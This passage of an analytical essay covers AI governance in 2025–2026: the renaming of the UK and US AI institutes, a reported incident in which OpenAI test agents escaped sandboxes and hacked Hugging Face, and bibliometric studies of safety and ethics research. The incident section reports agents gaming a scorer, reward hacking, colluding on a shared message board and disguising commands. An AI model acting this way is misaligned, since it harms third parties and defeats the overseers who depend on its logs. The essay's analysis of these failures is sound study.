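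OpenAI now keeps separate documents for its own use and for regulators. In May 2026, it published the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which explains how its practices meet the new laws, while keeping its older framework as the foundation of its approach. The new document serves as both the public summary that the European code requires and the framework that Californian law requires. Anthropic also uses separate documents for legal requirements that differ from its policy. There are innocent reasons to do this, because laws define catastrophe in their own ways and a company may want to do more than the law demands. Separate documents also let outsiders check for boundary-work by comparing what a company calls a safety problem in its own framework with what it calls a safety problem in its documents for regulators.

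## What changed when governments replaced "safety" with "security"?

Ministers decide what to call the public bodies that test companies' AI models. Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, around the time of Britain's AI Safety Summit. By June 2025 both had dropped "safety" from their names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose stated duties still include security.

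### Britain, February 2025

Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, announced the British change at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The renamed AI Security Institute would study AI's use in making chemical and biological weapons, in cyber attacks, and in crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. A new team would work on criminal misuse with the Home Office. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

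Kyle's reason, given in his *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, was that the institute's staff were scientists and not politicians, and were not deciding what counted as bias. Ten days later Kyle (2025) told Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, in a letter that his own department was dealing with bias through schemes such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination by AI. The letter gives no figures for staff or money, so it is hard to know how much work the department was doing.

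The press release doesn't mention AI escaping human control, but Kyle discussed it in a speech the same day. He said the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control, and that losing control of advanced systems would be catastrophic. The press release therefore gave a narrower idea of the institute's remit than the speech did.

### The United States, June 2025

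On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" (US Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). The center would be the AI industry's main government contact, test models under voluntary agreements and resist "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. It stayed inside NIST, the standards agency.

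| Subject | Britain, February 2025 | United States, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks | In | In, as "demonstrable risks" |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | In, with a new team | Not mentioned |
| Loss of control | In, according to Kyle's speech and letter | Not mentioned |
| Bias | Out; left to Kyle's department | Not mentioned |
| Speech | Out | No task, but Lutnick condemned "censorship" |
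| Foreign models | In, on the same terms as others | In, with special attention to backdoors and foreign influence |

The American list was not meant to be complete, since the department introduced its examples of risks with "such as". But the department mentioned covert, malicious behaviour only in adversaries' systems, and a model that an American company had trained badly could behave the same way.

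### How people read the changes

Many critics thought the governments were narrowing the subject, though they disagreed about what would be lost. TechRadar's news report *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* took "safety" to include misinformation from chatbots and the effects of AI on society. Experts interviewed for Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* thought a narrow definition might leave out biased decisions. One of them, Chris Sestito, who runs the AI security company HiddenLayer, doubted that anyone could sort problems neatly into bias and content, and feared that people would start to see AI safety as a form of censorship.

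The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, was less concerned about bias. In *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), published on the day of Kyle's speech, it objected that every harm on the British list had a clear perpetrator, though models running a power grid or a water supply might also malfunction without being attacked. It compared the focus on perpetrators to worrying about who is flying a plane while ignoring whether the plane is safe. It also pointed out that Chinese has one word, *ānquán*, for both safety and security, so the same change would be hard to make in Chinese.

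Others saw a change in whose interests came first. *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics* (Carvao, 2025) described the American decision as a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competition. *Contesting the AI-Cybersecurity Nexus* (Muller, 2025) warned that merging AI and cybersecurity in British policy could favour private companies' visions over democratic oversight, though it did not discuss the renaming. The British press release gives that worry some support, because it also announced an agreement with Anthropic to look for uses of AI in public services.

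A more hopeful reading is that the new name protected the old work from politicians who disliked the word "safety". Chris MacKenzie, of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, came close to this view in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcoming the continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name and crediting support from both parties. The stronger claim, that officials chose the name to protect the work, is plausible, but officials who did so would have had good reason not to say it.

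Kyle and Ian Hogarth, who chaired the British institute, presented the change as a proper focus on the most serious threats. Kyle promised a "renewed focus" but also said the institute's work "won't change". Hogarth said its focus had been on security from the start, which would mean that only the name needed correcting. Kyle's two statements suited different listeners, much as Tyndall's descriptions of science did. "Renewed focus" reassured people who thought the institute had been policing speech, and "won't change" reassured its staff and the companies that worked with it.

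### What the British institute did

Kyle's own speech is some of the best evidence of what the institute did under its old name. Its scientists had already measured models' knowledge of chemistry and biology, and had found ways around the safeguards of every model they tested. The institute had also made safety cases a research topic in 2024. This supports Hogarth and counts against the idea that the institute had neglected serious threats. But Kyle chose his examples for a security conference, so they may not be typical of its work.

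The clearest evidence against the Center for AI Policy's fear is the Alignment Project, an international fund of about £15 million that the institute launched in July 2025 for research on alignment and on controlling AI systems. An institute that cared only about criminals and foreign agents would have had little reason to fund such research. Nor was the fund a response to the break-in at Hugging Face, which made misbehaving agents an urgent subject for every government a year later.

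Some research on social effects also continued. The AI Security Institute's website features a large study, published in *Science*, of how chatbots persuade people, along with a comparison of open and closed models' hacking abilities. Persuasion is closely related to misinformation, which TechRadar thought the institute had stopped studying. But Kyle had explicitly excluded a different kind of social research, such as checking whether a hiring tool treats women fairly.

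By late 2026 loss of control was near the top of the institute's concerns. In October it was working with the National Cyber Security Centre on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). These incidents might spread faster and more widely than the emergencies governments usually prepare for. At the end of November the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham. They believed, with great uncertainty, that AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes their judgement that "current safety techniques have significant limitations".

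Burnham responded with a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and a proposal for an international agreement on "AI safety". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out his four guardrails. The first is that "AI does what we want" and that people can tell when it goes wrong and step in. Alignment researchers work on roughly the first half of this, and safety and security engineers both have methods for the second. "Safety" thus returned to official speeches less than two years after Kyle removed it from the institute's name, though the institute kept its new name.

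Social harms also stayed on the government's agenda, but other parts of government mostly handled them. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, mentioned a ban on using AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent, and joint work with another minister, Lisa Nandy, on new harms. In Abbott's terms this is a division of labour. People who study discrimination lost a claim on the best-known British body in the field, even if officials elsewhere took up some of the problems.

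The institute's staff and grants are harder to compare. Narayan said in October 2026 that it had over a hundred technical experts, but that total doesn't show how their work is split between alignment, crime and cyber attacks, or whether the split has changed since 2024. The Alignment Project shows that the institute was willing to pay for alignment research, but not what share of its grants that research received.

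### What the American center did

The American center's staff soon went beyond Lutnick's list. In December 2025 they published an account of how models cheat in tests of AI agents, which can happen without an attacker. NIST's *CAISI Research Blog* mentions the account alongside competitions to attack models.

In January 2026 the center asked companies and researchers for advice in NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). A summary, *CAISI issues request for information about securing AI agent systems*, lists the concerns as prompt injection, tampering with training data and misaligned objectives. The center had put misaligned objectives, which alignment researchers regard as their problem, under "security" and invited the security community to help address them.

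This suggests the American renaming narrowed the technical work less than Lutnick's statement implied. It is weaker evidence that the new name protected anybody. The old institute had an initial budget of $10 million in March 2024, according to the EA Crux Project's wiki page *US AI Safety Institute*. In November 2026 the center still had $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to an Associated Press report on ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

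The center's leadership was also unstable. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and the head of NIST has stood in since. The center also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular models performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. It still issues guidance, including a draft, open for comment until February 2027, on measuring how much AI helps people do things they otherwise couldn't. Outsiders can therefore see what the center recommends but no longer what it finds in its tests, so once the reports stop, they can only guess how its research compares with its work before the shift to "security".

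The new name may still have protected the institute. In February 2025, Axios reported that the old institute might soon lose staff, and it might have closed if it had not been renamed.

The federal government then adopted "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and the center changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate, according to Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page describes the center's role in almost the same words as in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

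### Who gains from the word

Of Abbott's three arenas, the renamings affected public opinion and the law more than the workplace. People still use the two words loosely in public. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) called the American body a "security center" in June, and the Associated Press called it the "center for AI safety" in November, though its name contained neither word on either date. Dane Sherrets of HackerOne, which runs bug bounties, told Axios that some of the British institute's safety work seemed to be continuing, citing efforts to prevent AI-generated child abuse images. Kyle had used the same work as an example of security.

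Calling a problem "security" makes it easier for some officials to claim responsibility for it. In October 2026 the White House chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a task force on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). A month later, two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to the White House. Critics feared that politicians might alter or mute the center's findings to please the industry. Others hoped that being closer to the president would bring it more attention and money. The renaming probably made such moves easier to justify, but the summer's incidents would have drawn in intelligence officials whatever the center was called.

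The effect of the new wording on funding is just as hard to trace. Burnham's government announced £500 million for testing advanced AI, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, on top of an earlier £200 million. The announcement doesn't divide the sum between these purposes. A security company that protects councils and a researcher who studies why models deceive people could both cite it as support for their field, though one of them might receive almost nothing.

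Legislation may have more lasting effects. Both governments renamed their institutes without new legislation, but an American bill that a House committee approved in June 2026 would give the center a basis in law. British ministers are considering whether the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and related rules should cover loss of control. The bill would require providers of essential services, such as hospitals, to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

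Suppose a hospital's AI scheduling assistant finds a manager's password and cancels 50 operations to clear a backlog. The hospital could argue that it had nothing to report if the law covers only attacks, but it would have to tell the authorities if the law also covers loss of control. In that case, it would probably first call its cyber security contractor, who would get the work even though the cause probably lay in how the developer trained the model.

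## Was the July 2026 Hugging Face break-in a failure of alignment or of security?

OpenAI (2026) announced the break-in on 21 July under the heading "Security" and called it a "security incident". Three days later a spokesperson called it "an important moment for AI safety", according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The spokesperson may not have thought hard about the word "safety", but security engineers and alignment researchers spent the next two months arguing over which description was right. Each description assigned the incident to a different group of experts.

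### What happened

In early July OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and without internet access, and had switched off some of the usual safeguards for the test.

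Some agents got stuck and found a way to leave messages for one another through a service they all used to install software. They then reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of its servers and copied four private collections of code, according to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. An internal research model did most of this. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and never intended to release it.

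Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI found out on 20 July, while following up an alarm about agents attacking its own network.

### What the agents were after

OpenAI let three outside researchers work on its premises for six days. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and the third was Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had doubted that AI companies would write convincing safety cases. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them used the message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack.

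At most about 6% of the agents ever used the board, but more than 90% of the 533 agents active on it during the attack quickly took part. Wijk and colleagues report that agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected it to help the group's efforts to cheat and were generally inclined to help other agents.

The investigators found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could pass off flags obtained by cheating as legitimate. Early accounts, such as Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, had said that the agents broke in to steal the answers. But within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the exercises. They had also read about ExploitGym online and concluded that the scorer would check how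 they had obtained each flag. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

OpenAI's technical report puts more weight on the search for answers. The difference affects the remedy. Hiding the answers better can stop an agent that is looking for them, but it would not have stopped agents that already had them and were trying to deceive the grader.

Some agents refused to take part. OpenAI's summary of its findings, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), quotes one agent on the attack: "clearly unethical. We won't." Another stopped because it had no authority to run code on Hugging Face's systems, but carried on after a different agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

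The investigation concentrated on the week from 7 to 13 July and left out the models' earlier training, OpenAI's handling of the incident and its planned remedies. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. They took no fee but accepted roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove confidential material from their report, but they say they noted any important removals.

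### "Not an AI story"

Many security engineers thought the break-in had a dull explanation. *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (Horatau, 2026) calls it a major failure of security operations. OpenAI put the agents in sandboxes, which are closed environments for running untrusted code. Security engineers have dealt with leaky sandboxes for more than 30 years and assume that any sandbox will eventually fail, so they put further barriers around it and watch for escapes. OpenAI instead gave separate agents access to a shared service that was connected to the internet.

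Horatau is at least as critical of the response. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the responders correctly traced it to agents using the shared service as a message board. But the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. OpenAI investigated properly only after the agents' traffic had taken the service down on 4 July. After a later stage of the attack, material the agents had left behind remained accessible to another model, which used it to regain control on 19 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings.

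Hugging Face's remedies fit this diagnosis. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company replaced stolen credentials, tightened the controls on its servers, arranged for serious alarms to reach someone within minutes and told the police. The company could have taken the same steps after a break-in by people.

The dispute was also about language. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, calls the incident more a systems problem than an alignment problem. He objects to a widely read essay that described "agent civilizations" whose members sacrificed themselves, and would prefer something closer to an air accident report. Wijk and colleagues describe the same behaviour more drily, as experiments in which an agent risked failing its own exercise to get information for the others. The choice of words affects the diagnosis, because readers who picture a civilisation are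 unlikely to ask about network settings.

Security engineers disagreed about whether the incident was routine. Hamiel (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the OpenAI/HuggingFace Incident*, published two days after OpenAI's announcement, appealed for perspective because "everyone in cybersecurity" was losing their minds. Some security engineers also wanted a larger role in the debate. In September, Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra briefed American senators on the dangers of AI. Lee (2026), in *Secure What Is Already Here*, complained that nobody at the briefing represented cybersecurity, forensics or incident response. This is a claim to jurisdiction in Abbott's sense, and a reasonable one after a summer of hacking. But Cotra was one of the three people who had investigated the break-in at OpenAI, so the senators heard from somebody who knew the case well.

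Horatau's account explains how the agents got out but is weaker on why they tried. Horatau says the model "did exactly what you'd expect it to do", which was to use gaps in its environment to reach its goal. Many alignment researchers would agree, and would say this is what worries them. Like the office assistant that used a manager's password, these agents had a developer who could have trained them differently.

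### Why alignment writers rejected "routine"

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thought OpenAI had understood its failure too narrowly. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), he says the company is wrong to believe the problem is "mostly prosaic". He also complains that the technical report quotes almost none of the models' reasoning, which is true, though the summary OpenAI published the same day quotes a good deal of it.

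He stresses that an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board in late May and let the work continue. He also stresses that one of the models that attacked OpenAI's own network on 19 July belonged to the same family as Astra, which the company was about to release. OpenAI confirms both facts but adds that the model's later training differed from Astra's.

The best evidence for an alignment failure comes from before the hacking test. According to OODA Loop's *What Happened*, models still in training set up a message board to share ways of hacking and cheating, and they did not have the excuse that someone was testing their hacking. OpenAI's technical report dates the first such message to 12 May, when an agent that could not access a protein database left a note asking whether any other agent had the file.

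OpenAI then reviewed the training records. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program by sending it inputs and studying the outputs. The agent found a way to read the hidden program, copied it and received full reward, so the training made such behaviour more likely. Over one of the training runs that produced the main model, agents increasingly probed parts of their environment that they were not supposed to access. A badly designed sandbox cannot by itself explain why this probing increased during training.

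Poor security did contribute to poor alignment, however. The copied program earned a reward only because the exercise had a security flaw. OpenAI also admits that faulty settings left some training tasks impossible to complete as intended, and agents were especially likely to probe their environment when their tools did not work. The models earned rewards by exploiting flaws in their training environments, and had become good at it by July.

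The two groups also stop looking for causes at different points. An engineer can stop at the shared service, because it is something to fix. METR wants investigators to go back to the training data. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training records for similar behaviour. For the most thorough investigations, it suggests removing parts of the data to see how the model's behaviour changes. That would be expensive, but an investigation that ends at the sandbox cannot show whether the next model has learned the same behaviour.

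### OpenAI's two sets of lessons

OpenAI did not choose between the diagnoses. It gave security and alignment a chapter each.

| | Lessons for security | Lessons for alignment |
|---|---|---|
| What went wrong | Controls were too weak, and relied too much on one another, for models this capable | Training rewarded cheating and probing; agents would not give up, and they took on other agents' goals |
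| Who might do it next | Attackers who use groups of agents deliberately | OpenAI's own models |
| Remedy | Stricter isolation, several independent barriers, constant attacks on its own defences | Rewards for stopping safely and reporting broken tasks; limits on misbehaviour that trigger action during training |
| Evidence that it worked | Simulated attackers, including OpenAI's own models, fail to get out | The behaviour becomes rare in tests, provided that the tests resemble real work |

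The last row, which is an inference from the remedies, shows why security engineers tend to trust their half of the plan more. A barrier either holds against a particular attack or it doesn't, whereas a model that behaves well in 10,000 tests may still behave differently in a situation nobody thought to test.

Much of the security chapter is about other organisations. It advises them to stop assuming that sophisticated attacks need constant human direction, and predicts that criminals will soon use groups of agents. This advice is useful and probably right, but it moves attention from what OpenAI built to what everyone will soon face. Horatau objects to this shift, arguing that nearly everything the report presents as a capability of the models also depended on the environment.

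The alignment chapter attributes the behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible exercises, persistent models, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their task. None of these was rare, though the combination may have been unexpected. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises, OpenAI had trained the main model to persist, and agents had been leaving one another messages since May.

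According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the break-in was as much a failure of alignment as of security. The technical report then drops the distinction, saying that agents' behaviour can take forms that "do not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". OpenAI is therefore adding a procedure for misbehaving models to its existing plan for AI safety incidents. The procedure will specify which teams must respond and who can stop a run. In Abbott's terms this is a new settlement, and OpenAI reached it before it proposed safety cases for training that September. OpenAI also listed the monitoring of models' written reasoning separately from both security and alignment, perhaps because security engineers and alignment researchers both have a good claim to it.

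### Kapoor and Narayanan's middle position

In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) offer what they call a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. The two computer scientists are best known for arguing that people should treat AI as a normal technology, which makes their concessions to the safety community more significant.

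They agree with the security engineers that OpenAI did not take adequate precautions, that known methods would have prevented the break-in, and that it was mainly a failure of security. They reject the assumption that an agent outside its operators' control is inherently catastrophic. They think experts should identify particular dangers, such as hacking or biological weapons, and build defences against each.

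They agree with the safety community that action is urgent and that nobody has solved the problem of controlling agents. Methods from the 1990s will not be enough as the agents improve. They want research on better controls, tools that make existing controls easy to use, and changes inside companies so that staff use them. They expect extra money to do more good if companies spend it on control than on alignment.

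They also say they paid too little attention to harm that models could do during development and testing, before release. They were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. And because AI's abilities are uneven, they underestimated how fast it might improve in a single field such as hacking.

Their second admission is generous to the safety community, but the first counts against their own method. Experts who defend against particular dangers need a good list of them, and two careful people had left this one off theirs. An alignment researcher would say that training models not to attack strangers protects people even from attacks nobody has thought of.

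Kapoor and Narayanan are optimistic partly because, they argue, rogue agents came to public attention while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks, so society has time to respond. But an OpenAI team noticed the message board in late May, and the company did not shut the tests down until July. These early signs help only if somebody acts on them, and Kapoor and Narayanan leave open whether companies will change.

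A more technical objection concerns the agents' attempts to hide what they were doing. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had learned to make one command look like another in their transcripts. This happened in about 7% of the transcripts examined, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. Both statements could be true if they concern different records. The agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer, showed little sign of trying to fool people, and wrote openly about it in their reasoning. Control depends heavily on such records, so it would become much harder if later models hid their reasoning, as many alignment researchers expect them to.

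The middle position also moves the boundary between AI safety and security, because Kapoor and Narayanan describe AI control as security for AI agents, while alignment researchers were already using the term for their own work. A researcher at Redwood could accept most of their recommendations and still say that the work had always belonged to AI safety. How the work is classified matters little for preventing break-ins, but it could greatly affect who gets funding.

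### Changing one thing at a time

The diagnoses become easier to compare if we imagine that OpenAI had fixed only one thing before July.

If OpenAI had built the isolation that Horatau describes and trained the same models in the same way, the agents would still have got stuck on the same exercises and tried to cheat, but nothing within their reach would have led to the internet. Hugging Face would almost certainly have been safe. OpenAI first tried a smaller fix, blocking the routes it knew about on 5 and 6 July. It resumed the tests on the 7th, and the agents were back on the internet on the 8th. After the break-in, OpenAI removed the shared service from that environment altogether.

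Better isolation would do less to prevent the next incident. A company can isolate a test, but not an office assistant that has to read email and look things up. A model that learned in training to probe its surroundings may keep doing so in that job. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers say better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

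If OpenAI had left the isolation as it was but improved the models' behaviour, fewer agents might have attacked. After the incident, OpenAI ran ExploitGym again, giving models the instructions and surrounding software that its customers' models get. Attempts to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. If all the misbehaviour in July had fallen by the same factor, about 12 agents would have used the message board and seven would have attacked. Seven agents among tens of thousands might never have found one another. But a single agent found both the login details and the first way into Hugging Face's servers, so one of the seven could still have done harm alone.

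Those figures come from preliminary experiments that OpenAI designed after it knew what to look for. They also measure the effect of better instructions rather than better training, so they are weak evidence of how much alignment research would have helped. Hugging Face would still have to defend itself against criminals who use other models, however well OpenAI's models behaved.

OpenAI could also have changed the test by dropping the 198 exercises that no model had ever solved, which would probably have prevented much of the trouble. It found that 93% of the exercises the agents discussed on the message board were among these 198, so an unsolved exercise was about 47 times as likely to appear there as a solved one. ExploitGym's creators had warned that some exercises might be impossible. But nobody could easily tell an impossible exercise from a very hard one, and the very hard ones are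 the most useful for judging how dangerous a model might be.

The easiest thing to change would have been the staff's response. If the staff on call had stopped the test on 27 June, and nobody had restarted it until they understood the message board, the break-in two weeks later would probably not have happened, even with the same models and the same sandbox. An alarm did go off that day, and the people who answered it understood what the agents were doing, but they may have thought that hacking looked normal in a test of hacking. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face, but another alarm would not have corrected that judgement. OpenAI's new rule might have, because staff now have to pause the activity behind the most serious alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

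A system safety engineer would probably start with a command that nobody gave, a kind of failure that Mylius's analysis had looked for a year earlier. Outsiders know less about this part of the incident than any other. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to study how the models behaved, and brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check the technical findings and advise on changes. The resulting independent report does not cover how OpenAI's staff responded, which OpenAI is still reviewing itself.

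### Who has to answer for it

Courts and regulators can largely avoid the question of which field failed. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). "Safeguards" covers sandboxes, monitoring and training alike. The important question is whether the attack was foreseeable, and OpenAI's own documents are awkward for the company on this point. OpenAI calls the combination of events unexpected, but it also says that cheating of this kind is a long-standing problem in AI and that some early signs should have led it to act sooner.

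By mid-October, the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, 2026). In early December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month because both had disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

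Kapoor and Narayanan also want policymakers to make clear that companies are liable for what their agents do. A week after the announcement, Klonick (2026) warned in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that self-serving hype about rogue AI would steer regulators towards the wrong fixes. That doesn't seem to have happened with the lawsuit or the Commission's questions, since both concern what the companies did.

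The more serious obstacle in Europe is the AI Act's exemption for research, which some lawyers argue puts this kind of testing beyond the law's reach. If they are right, the Act covers the models that OpenAI sells, but not the experiment in which a model it never meant to sell broke into Hugging Face.

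## How far apart are the groups?

People who write position papers and newsletters about an event like the Hugging Face break-in may disagree more than colleagues who never join the argument. Several researchers have therefore tried to measure how far apart the groups are by counting who publishes together, on which topics and in which venues. Most of these researchers compare AI safety with AI ethics. Security engineers and system safety engineers either don't appear in the counts or are counted under "safety".

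### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2026), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They kept the 6,442 papers, by 20,690 authors, that contained a safety or ethics keyword and that a language model judged relevant. About 45% of these papers contained only safety keywords, about 45% contained only ethics keywords, and the other 9.5% contained both.

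They then measured homophily, the tendency of people to work with others like themselves. Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. The figure was 73.5% for collaborations that involved a safety researcher and 68.2% for those that involved an ethics researcher.

The overall figure is higher than either group's because each collaboration across the fields counts against both groups but only once in the total. The percentages imply that for every 100 collaborations between two safety researchers, there were about 77 between two ethics researchers and 36 across the fields. So 177 of 213 collaborations, or 83%, were within a field. If the same people had chosen partners without regard to field, only about half would have been.

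About half of these authors (2,328 of 4,564) were mixed, because their papers contained keywords from both fields. But the three percentages are exactly consistent with each other if each person counted belongs to either safety or ethics. Roytburg and Miller may have assigned each mixed author to the nearer field or left the mixed authors out. If they left them out, the 83% describes only the half of the authors who were least likely to cross over.

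Another measure from Roytburg and Miller suggests a smaller gap. If Ann has written a paper with Bob and Bob has written one with Carol, Ann and Carol are two steps apart. Of all possible pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, 16.9% were connected within five steps. When they randomly shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" among the same authors, the figure was 21.5%.

Roytburg and Miller also found that the links between the fields depend on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors were on 58% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, and the best-connected 5% were on 88%. They call this "extreme fragility", but the figures were still 53% and 86% after they shuffled the safety and ethics labels. This suggests that the whole network depends on a few prolific people, and that the division between safety and ethics adds only a little to that dependence.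 When they removed the 100 best-connected authors, the share of collaborations within one field rose only from 83.1% to 85.8%.

The study covers conference papers but not journals or preprints. It measures only co-authorship, so it does not capture contact between researchers who read each other's work but don't write together.

### What counts as a safety paper

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) examined what the two fields study by using language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences. They defined safety narrowly, as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. They chose this definition because companies use a similar one in their policies on catastrophic risk. Their ethics category covers harms to people and groups, such as discrimination and loss of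 privacy.

By these definitions, safety grew from 34 papers in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of papers at these conferences. Ethics stayed between 5% and 7% and had 1,213 papers in 2025, so safety had just overtaken it.

About 11% of safety papers mentioned any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race, six of them only in passing, and none named Black communities. Silva and Oduro found 254 papers that focused on race, and only three used the vocabulary of safety to describe racial harm. More than half of the 254 appeared at three ethics conferences that published 2.5% of all the papers.

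Some of the papers on race were about safety measures. Researchers had found that filters for toxic language, and some methods of alignment training, harm speakers of African American English. Suppose the company with the office assistant adds a filter that holds back abusive emails, and the filter often mistakes this dialect for abuse. People who build such filters need to know about these findings, but the researchers published them as ethics research.

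Silva and Oduro's result may come from their definitions, which put social bias in language models under ethics unless a paper treated it mainly as a safety problem. They acknowledge this and offer three checks that they say don't depend on the categories. The vocabulary each paper uses for racial harm and the conference where it appeared are both good checks. The third, how often safety papers mention race, isn't really independent, because the definitions had already excluded most papers on racial bias from the safety category.

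They also checked the labels. A second language model gave the same label to 96% of the 254 papers on race. One author then reviewed 131 labels on which the two models differed and chose the original for 73% of them, though an outsider would have been a better judge.

Their most useful check compares their categories with Roytburg and Miller's, using 4,317 papers that appear in both studies:

| Roytburg and Miller's label | Papers | Ethics in *Whose Safety?* | Safety | Reliability | General machine learning |
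|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 2,091 | 81.1% | 4.7% | 4.5% | 9.6% |
| Safety | 1,882 | 9.6% | 27.3% | 31.0% | 32.1% |
| Explainability | 344 | 18.3% | 19.2% | 44.5% | 18.0% |

The studies mostly agree about which papers are ethics but not about which are safety. Roytburg and Miller count work that makes ordinary models more robust as safety, while Silva and Oduro class it as reliability. The studies therefore describe different groups, and we can't combine their results to conclude that an isolated group of safety researchers ignores race. Silva and Oduro also didn't check the reliability papers for race, so we don't know what they would have found under a wider definition. Under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's much broader definition, most of the 254 papers on race would be safety papers.

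Silva and Oduro explain their results using the work of the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argues that the modern West treats well-off white men as if they were the whole of humanity. They think whether a harm counts as a catastrophe or as bias depends on who is harmed. Their counts are consistent with this, but also with a more ordinary explanation, that people who study race went to the conferences that welcomed them and stayed there. That explanation works less well for the research on toxicity filters, which safety researchers had practical reasons to take up.

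Company policies follow a similar pattern. Most frameworks for the worst AI risks have no threshold for discrimination, although NVIDIA's covers unlawful discrimination at scale and Cohere's covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use. The British government made a similar distinction when it told its AI institute not to focus on bias.

### How much safety research concerns extinction?

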